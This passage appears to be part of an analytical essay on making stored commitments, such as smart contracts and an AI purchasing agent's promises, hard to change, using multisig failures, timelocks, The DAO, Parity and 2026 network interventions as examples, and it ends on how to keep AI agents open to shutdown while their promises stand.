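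BlockSec, Blockaid and Four Pillars argue that a timelock would have helped, and Four Pillars recommends at least 48 hours for such a change. The other three council members would then have had two days, instead of seconds, to notice the transfer of control. They might still have missed it. Signs of the long-lasting approvals had been visible on the blockchain for nine days. But a pending transfer of control to an unknown address would have been much easier to interpret.

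### When several approvers count as one

At Bybit, deceiving three people took the attackers little more effort than deceiving one, because all three relied on the same website. Let *s* be the probability that an attacker controls a source of information that every approver trusts. If that is enough to fool them all, and otherwise each of *m* required approvers errs independently with probability *q*, a harmful change succeeds with probability

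*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*^*m*.

For *s* = 1% and *q* = 10%, the probability is 1.1% with three required approvers and 1.0% with ten. Adding approvers can't reduce it below *s*. The company would do better to give one approver a separate source of information.

The source that signers all trust can also be a machine. In *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) point out that a group of signers can all endorse the same malicious request if each trusts one compromised approval service. They discuss the October 2026 attack on Binance, another exchange, which lost about 6.3 billion dollars and initially reported no evidence that its private keys had leaked. They use it to ask how an exchange could stop theft by someone who controls a service that is allowed to request signatures.

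In their design, every group large enough to sign must include a participant that compares the exact transaction with the customer's instructions, which it receives by a separate route. A prototype rejected all 1,200 invalid test requests and accepted 3,000 valid ones. When the researchers corrupted the source of the customers' instructions, malicious requests got through, but a separate spending budget still limited the damage. The requests were synthetic, and the prototype did not produce real signatures or process real transactions.

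Other proposals give human signers better information. Collins supports a standard under which a signing device shows a short code calculated from the transaction. The signer calculates the expected code on another device and compares the two. This could have exposed the Bybit fraud, because the code for the intended transfer would not have matched the one on the signing device. It would help less if someone had persuaded the signer to approve the wrong transaction, because the codes would match. That signer needs a plain description of what the transaction does, which a companion standard aims to provide.

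Blockaid sells an automated signer that simulates each transaction and rejects those that break the owner's rules. If its signature is required on top of the same number of human signatures as before, it can only make a harmful change harder. But the product has an override path, and an attacker may find it easier to use that path than to get a harmful transaction past the signer. The reliability of a simulation also depends on where it runs. CertiK reports that in an earlier theft from Radiant Capital, attackers had compromised the developers' computers, and simulations did not reveal the fraud.

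The way people store keys can also undermine a multisignature. In June 2026, an attacker had enough valid signatures to replace the token code of Humanity Protocol, a digital identity project. We can't tell from the number of signatures how many people or devices the attacker had to compromise. If one employee holds three keys, or three people keep backups in the same online account, one break-in can satisfy a three-signature rule.

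Two managers who read only the purchasing agent's summary of a proposed change also rely on the same source, and the fraudulent supplier may influence it. One of them could check the reason for the change without using the agent, for example by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

### Consent that does not expire

A signature on an ordinary Solana transaction expires after a minute or two if nobody submits the transaction. The Drift attackers used a legitimate feature that helps people sign offline by keeping a signed transaction valid indefinitely. According to BlockSec, a signer who regrets such an approval can't simply withdraw it, because only whoever controls a separate account tied to the transaction can cancel it.

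Lasting approvals help an attacker partly because the attacker can choose when to use them. At Drift, the attackers waited until about a minute after the team had made a successful test withdrawal.

The other is that the attacker does not have to deceive the approvers at the same time. Suppose each of five council members has a 1% chance per day of signing a harmful request, and the attacker needs two signatures. If approvals last for one day, two members have to sign on the same day, and the chance of this within 90 days is about 8%. If approvals never expire, the attacker can keep the first one and wait for another, and the chance rises to 91%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the members' mistakes as independent, but the two cases differ only in how long an approval lasts.

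Drift's change of membership correctly cancelled the approvals the attackers had collected, but the attackers obtained new ones within three days. Blockaid reports that four of the five members were new. BlockSec suggests that the handover may have helped the attackers, because people expect administrative requests at such a time.

An expiry date has to limit when an approval can be used, as well as when it can be created. Syed and colleagues note that marking a request as expired in an exchange's own software stops new signatures but doesn't necessarily cancel one that a signer has already released. The system that carries out the change has to reject the old signature.

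A company's commitment store would meet this need if each approval worked only once, covered one exact change and expired soon. The approval should also become invalid if the list of approvers or the current limit changes. The drawback is that managers must sign again whenever a legitimate change takes longer than the approval lasts.

### Rules that can change themselves

StablR, which issues tokens tied to the euro and the dollar, had three owners for an important contract, but one owner's signature was enough to act. This made the contract easier to attack than if it had a single owner, since an intruder needed only one of three keys. In May 2026 an intruder used one signature to replace the other two owners, who then no longer had the authority to reverse the change.

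The same thing can happen even when ordinary changes are well protected, as when the purchasing agent could edit the list of managers who approve a higher limit. If changing a commitment takes *m* signatures and changing the list of approvers takes *k*, an attacker needs only the smaller of *m* and *k*. Similarly, a 48-hour delay on changing a limit provides no real protection if someone can first set the delay to zero with immediate effect.

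In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), the philosopher Peter Suber studied this structure in law, asking whether a constitution's amendment clause can authorise its own replacement. The legal theorist Alf Ross had argued that it cannot, because the new clause would contradict the one it gets its authority from. Suber answered that legal systems do change such clauses, and that people's acceptance makes the change valid, not a formal proof.

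Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which players take turns proposing changes to the rules. Some of its initial rules are "immutable", but players can make such a rule mutable by a unanimous vote and then change it like any other. Ordinary changes eventually need only a majority. The unanimity requirement is itself an immutable rule, so a majority can't remove it first and then change everything else.

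The United States Constitution is less carefully drafted. It forbids any amendment that deprives a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, but it does not expressly forbid an amendment that repeals this protection. In principle, one amendment could repeal the protection and a second could then reduce a state's vote. Lawyers disagree about whether this would be valid, and a court might reject it as an evasion. A smart contract has no judge to reject such an evasion, so it will carry out both steps if its code permits each one.

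A contract's designers therefore have to apply its rules for change to the rules themselves. Shortening a 48-hour delay should take 48 hours, and replacing an approver should need at least as many signatures as changing the most important commitment those approvers control. The same protection has to cover every other way of replacing the rules. The attackers at Bybit got around the list of signers without changing it, by replacing the code that required three signatures.

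Strict rules of this kind make it harder to respond to a stolen key. The remaining approvers may want to remove its holder within minutes, but an intruder can also use a fast removal procedure, as StablR found. It is safer to let a few approvers suspend a key immediately, without lowering the number of signatures required, but make them wait before they add or replace anyone. An intruder could still suspend honest approvers and block legitimate changes, so a suspension should end automatically unless the full group confirms it.

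### What a delay costs in an emergency

A timelock also delays repairs. In September 2021 Compound, a lending service, released an update with a bug that let some users claim far too many of its tokens. Its founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any repair had to go through a seven-day process. Users claimed tokens worth tens of millions of dollars.

The best length for a delay depends on which danger is greater. Take a contract that holds 100 million dollars and assume that attackers get a harmful change approved once every fifty years on average. The owners need an average of 12 hours to notice such a change, with an exponential distribution, and can cancel it if they notice in time. The contract also needs an urgent repair every two years and loses 50,000 dollars for every hour the repair has to wait. With a delay of *D* hours, the expected cost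 per year in dollars is

2,000,000 × e^(−*D*/12) + 25,000 × *D*.

The last column of the table covers the case where someone can pause the contract immediately, which reduces the cost of waiting for a repair to $5,000 an hour.

| Delay | Yearly cost without a pause | Yearly cost with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 24 hours | $0.9 million | $0.3 million |
| 48 hours | $1.2 million | $0.2 million |
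| 7 days | $4.2 million | $0.4 million |

In this invented example, a week's delay without a pause costs more than no delay. With a pause, every delay in the table is better than none, and the best is about two days. The calculation leaves out some harms of pausing. Customers can't withdraw while the contract is paused, and a borrower may be unable to repay a loan in time. It also assumes that the owners check pending changes. If nobody does, a longer delay only makes repairs slower.

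Owners may want an emergency procedure that skips the delay to avoid these problems. Syed and colleagues warn that a power to pause must not become an unrestricted power to move money. Blockaid thinks Drift chose two signatures and no delay so that it could act quickly, but Drift's council could use the same procedure to transfer control of the whole platform to a new address. A council may need to stop withdrawals within minutes, but it rarely needs to transfer control that quickly. If a stolen key makes a transfer urgent, a pause can protect the money during the delay.

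## Contracts that nobody was meant to change: The DAO and Parity

Signatures and delays make a stored commitment harder to change, but somebody can still change it. The remaining option is to remove every way of changing it, so that there is no approver to deceive and no admin key to steal. Ethereum's early users put large sums into contracts of this kind, and two of those contracts, The DAO and Parity, failed badly.

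### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Investors bought tokens with ether and could vote on which projects to finance. BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”* reports that the fund had raised about 11.5 million ether by late May 2016. Investors could also leave by splitting their share off into a "child DAO", a new fund with the same rules.

The flaw was the order of steps in a split. The contract moved the investor's ether to the child DAO, paid out any reward the investor was owed, and only then reduced the investor's recorded balance. On Ethereum, a payment to a contract can trigger code in that contract. The attacker collected the reward with a contract whose code requested the same split again. The recorded balance had not changed yet, so The DAO moved the same amount again. An investor with 10 ether who repeated this thirty times would take out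 300.

On 17 June 2016 the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, just under a third of the fund, into a child DAO. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), by the law firm Travers Smith, values that ether at 50 to 60 million dollars at the time. Nobody could correct the code at The DAO's address. But the child DAO had the same rules as The DAO, so the attacker had to wait for a voting period to end before withdrawing anything. That gave everyone else a few weeks to respond, much as a timelock would have. Friendly programmers used the time to take most of the remaining ether through the same flaw before another thief could.

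### A change from outside the contract

A blockchain's record is whatever the computers that maintain it agree on. If enough of their owners install software that contains a different record, the record changes. Programmers call the change a hard fork when the old software rejects it.

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, did not want to decide alone. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that a vote weighted by ether would determine whether Geth, one of the main Ethereum programs, would support the fork by default. According to *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022), over 85% of the votes favoured the fork. The vote was not binding, since anyone running Geth could still choose the other setting.

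The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reports in *Hard Fork Completed* that it moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, where investors could exchange 100 tokens for 1 ether. That amount was more than three times what the attacker took because it included the ether that the friendly programmers had rescued. Buterin also reports that roughly 85% of miners, who added new blocks to the chain, worked on the forked version, a figure separate from the similar one for the vote.

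*EIP-779*, the official record of the fork (Detrio, 2017), describes it as an "irregular state change" that transferred balances from a list of accounts. The fork changed neither The DAO's code nor Ethereum's rules. An investor who had checked that nobody could replace The DAO's code would have been right, but the fork still moved the money. This time the change helped investors, although they had no way to secure or prevent it through the contract.

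Some people rejected the fork and kept the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker still had the ether. The foundation put its resources into the forked chain, as Buterin explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), and most users followed.

### Parity's missing library

Parity Technologies, an Ethereum software company, offered a multisignature wallet. According to HackerNoon, each wallet passed every request to a single shared contract, the library, which contained the code for sending money. Upgradeable contracts work in a similar way, but Parity's wallets had the library's address fixed in their code, so nobody could switch a wallet to malicious code, as the attackers later did at Bybit, or to a repaired library.

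Parity had published the library in July 2017, a day after an earlier theft from its wallets, without claiming ownership of it. On 6 November, a user called devops199 ran the library's set-up function, became its owner and used the owner's power to destroy it. The wallets still held their money but no longer had any code for sending it. Parity's report, quoted by Sophos, counted 587 wallets with 513,774.16 ether. Hacking Distributed (2017) gives 514,774, which differs by one digit and is probably a typing error. The ether was worth about 154 million dollars at the time and 242 million by mid-December.

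Parity could easily have fixed the mistake beforehand. According to the law firm Proskauer, someone had pointed it out in August and recommended that Parity run the set-up function itself, but Parity treated the recommendation as an improvement for a later update.

The library was also less permanent than it seemed. Hacking Distributed explains that the code at an Ethereum address could not be edited at that time, but it could be deleted. Anyone could get the access needed to delete the library. A commitment store that forbids edits but allows deletions has the same weakness.

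### Three failed attempts at a rescue

Fortune (2017) quotes the researcher Patrick McCorry as saying that only a hard fork could reactivate the library. Parity's first proposal, in December 2017, would have let developers put new code where a destroyed contract had been. Hacking Distributed objected that this would apply to other contracts too, so the creator of an exchange, for example, could destroy it and install a program that forwarded customers' deposits to the creator. Rescuing Parity's users this way would have made many contracts changeable when their users had never agreed to that.

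In February 2018, Phifer, Levy and Youngblom proposed *EIP-867*, a standard form for requests to recover lost money, for use when the people directly affected agreed on the right outcome. It would not have approved any particular request. The proposal is now marked as stagnant.

Parity's supporters then asked for a single exception that would restore the library with code that nobody could claim or destroy. In the public discussion of *EIP-999*, opponents worried that Parity had an incentive to bribe people, and that somebody would have to choose which losses deserved a rescue. One participant pointed out that critics had rejected the general process because rescues should be rare, but were now rejecting the single case because everyone should have the same chance. According to Bitcoinist, the vote was 330 against, 300 in favour and 9 who didn't care. Parity's chief executive was still arguing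 for a rescue when Fortune (2019) interviewed her.

Parity had the better case in one respect, since there was no thief and nobody else claimed the money. But there was also no deadline, the frozen ether didn't threaten anyone else, and people had seen the earlier fork split the network. Whatever the reasons, the code did not determine which group got its money back.

The amount at stake probably mattered as well. A participant in the EIP-999 discussion asked whether someone who lost everything by naming the wrong owner would also deserve a rescue, even though the sum was insignificant to the network. Nobody will fork a blockchain over a purchasing agent's promise to pay 80 dollars, so an error in an unchangeable contract for that amount is permanent.

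### Freezes and recoveries in 2026

Some newer networks make intervention much easier by giving a small group the power to act. One of them, Arbitrum, processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results on Ethereum. Any nine of the twelve members of its Security Council can replace its core contracts immediately. In April 2026, thieves who had stolen about $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO held 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, on Arbitrum.

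Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council took the ether without the thieves' key. The council replaced the code of a contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could impersonate any sender. It then sent a transfer that appeared to come from the thieves' address and restored the original code. According to Travers Smith, these steps formed one indivisible transaction. The ether went to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it.

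The Binance theft in October led to more interventions. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that companies froze about $2.67 billion in tokens they had issued, while Arbitrum's council froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of the network's own tokens. The attacker still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which no company can freeze. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by December, a vote to give Binance the assets frozen on Arbitrum had enough support to meet quorum.

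Polygon, another network, plans a fork closer to the one in 2016. After thefts from Binance and the betting site Polymarket, the operators who produce Polygon's blocks refused to process transactions from five addresses. CryptoPotato's *Polygon Eyes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49 Million POL* describes a proposal to set those addresses' balances to zero and credit the same amounts to the two companies. CoinGape's *Polygon Proposes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49M Stolen POL* (2026) values the balances at 6.5 million dollars, about a ninth of what the attacker took from The DAO. Polygon scheduled a test for 3 December and aimed to carry out the fork on 10 December, according to EconoTimes' *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout* (2026).

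| Case | Who could act | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | most of the network's operators | moved the balances |
| Parity, 2017 | most of the network's operators | nothing |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | nine council members | froze the ether, pending a further decision |
| Tokens stolen from Binance, October 2026 | the companies that issued them | froze the tokens |
| Polygon, late 2026 | block producers, then the network's operators | blocked five addresses and planned to move the balances |

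### The dispute over intervening

Supporters of the April freeze argued on Arbitrum's forum that the thieves would have moved the ether before a full vote could finish. They also approved of the council only freezing the ether and leaving its release to a later decision.

Many critics on the forum agreed that the freeze was right, but they were concerned that the council could impersonate any address for any purpose and had published no rules about when it would do so. They asked for the power to have a defined scope and an end date, and for a report after each use. Restoring the original code did not resolve this concern, because the same nine members could replace it again the next day. An attacker who deceived nine members, as others had deceived three at Bybit, would have the same power. *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) raised the issue of control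 over upgrades again after the October freeze.

Travers Smith is more concerned about mistakes. Investigators might trace stolen money to the wrong address, and the address's innocent owner would have a claim against whoever received the money and perhaps against the council. Anyone with the power to intervene can also be ordered to use it. After a theft of $320 million in 2022, the High Court in England ordered the company behind Oasis, a crypto finance service, to use a weakness in its own contracts to recover assets. Like Schelling's truck driver who can't open the lock, a company that could not have moved the assets could not have carried out such an order.

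In Bitcoin We Trust's *Bitcoin Has No Blacklist. The FBI Wants One Around It* (2026) criticises the reach of the FBI's request that operators block funds derived from the Binance thieves' addresses, as well as the addresses themselves. Geisler's *Gerechtigkeit gegen Code* describes a plan by Mark Karpelès, who ran the failed exchange Mt. Gox, to make a one-time change to Bitcoin's own rules so that the exchange's creditors could get back about 80,000 bitcoin stolen in 2011. Critics reply that nobody could then say where such corrections would stop.

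A creditor needs to know who governs the network a contract runs on and what it would take to make them act. Whether a contract without an admin key can be changed may depend on thousands of operators on one network and on nine people on another.

### Stopping an agent without cancelling its promises

AI developers insist on being able to correct their systems. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic tells its models to put safety first when aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. An agent whose promises nobody can cancel may seem incompatible with both documents.

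If the promise binds the company and not the model, nobody needs the power to erase the promise in order to stop the model. For example, the company that owes the paper supplier 80 dollars can switch the agent off, retrain it or replace it while the debt stays in the commitment store.

A contract that fined the company for every hour the agent was off would discourage the company from stopping it. The company also has to be able to stop everything that acts on the agent's behalf. If a smart contract pays a supplier automatically each week, switching off the model won't stop the payments, so the contract needs its own pause.

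A pause also has to be hard to get around. Polygon's block list was a suspension, since it kept the thieves from moving the money and did not give it to anyone else. But it did not cover every route. The attacker offered about 219,450 POL in fees to get one transaction through, and reportedly offered cash to operators. Polygon gave the list's weakness as a reason for the fork, which was a permanent change.

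For the customer, a suspension is the same as a cancellation if the agent never has to resume the promised delivery. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example pays 10 in advance for something worth 15, and its value falls by 0.5 for each day of delay. The buyer breaks even if delivery is ten days late. If the company can suspend the delivery for at most seven days, the buyer still gains 1.5 in the worst case. If it can suspend the delivery forever, the buyer can lose the full 10. The limit has to apply to the total suspended time, because otherwise the company could start a new suspension as soon as the last one ended.

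The cap can limit how long the customer waits without limiting how long the agent stays off, since the agent may still be unsafe on the eighth day. After seven days an employee could deliver the goods, or the contract could pay compensation from money the company had set aside. The company couldn't use that money for anything else in the meantime, and compensation is a poor substitute for keeping some promises, such as a promise to keep a supplier's prices secret.

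Fraud is harder to handle. If a doctored invoice led the agent to promise $80,000, automatic compensation would pay the fraudster. Somebody must be able to decide during the suspension that the promise was never valid, which means having the power to revoke it. The company could give that power to an arbitrator whom both sides had accepted in advance, and limit it to claims of fraud or error. The supplier would then depend on the arbitrator's judgement rather than the company's.

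### Expiry dates and replacements

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last without letting anyone cancel early. Suppose, for illustration, that a commitment has a 2% chance each month of becoming seriously wrong, because of a hidden error or a change in circumstances. The chance rises to about 21% over a year and 70% over five years, so a permanent contract is a much greater risk than one that nobody can change for a month.

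What should happen at expiry depends on the commitment. When a spending limit expires, the agent should be unable to spend until someone renews the limit. Otherwise an attacker could get around it by waiting. When a promise to deliver expires, the customer loses the right to the goods, but they knew the date from the start and could plan for it. The clock should stop during a suspension so that the company can't suspend a promise until it lapses. Very short terms also provide little commitment, because a company that must renew a promise every morning can drop it with a day's notice.

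The other intermediate design lets a new commitment replace the old one if the creditor consents. For example, the company might offer to pay the supplier 85 dollars on Monday instead of 80 on Friday. The store should end the old promise and start the new one in a single step, so that a failure halfway cannot leave the supplier with neither. The old terms stand unless the supplier agrees, and it may refuse or demand a high price for agreeing.

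When nobody can change a contract, its developers can still publish a corrected version and invite customers to move their money to it. Each customer decides whether to move, so nobody gains power over the others. However, the old contract has to work well enough to let them leave. Parity's customers could not have moved their money, because they had lost the code for sending it. The DAO's investors could leave through its split function, but the attacker was using that same function to empty the fund.
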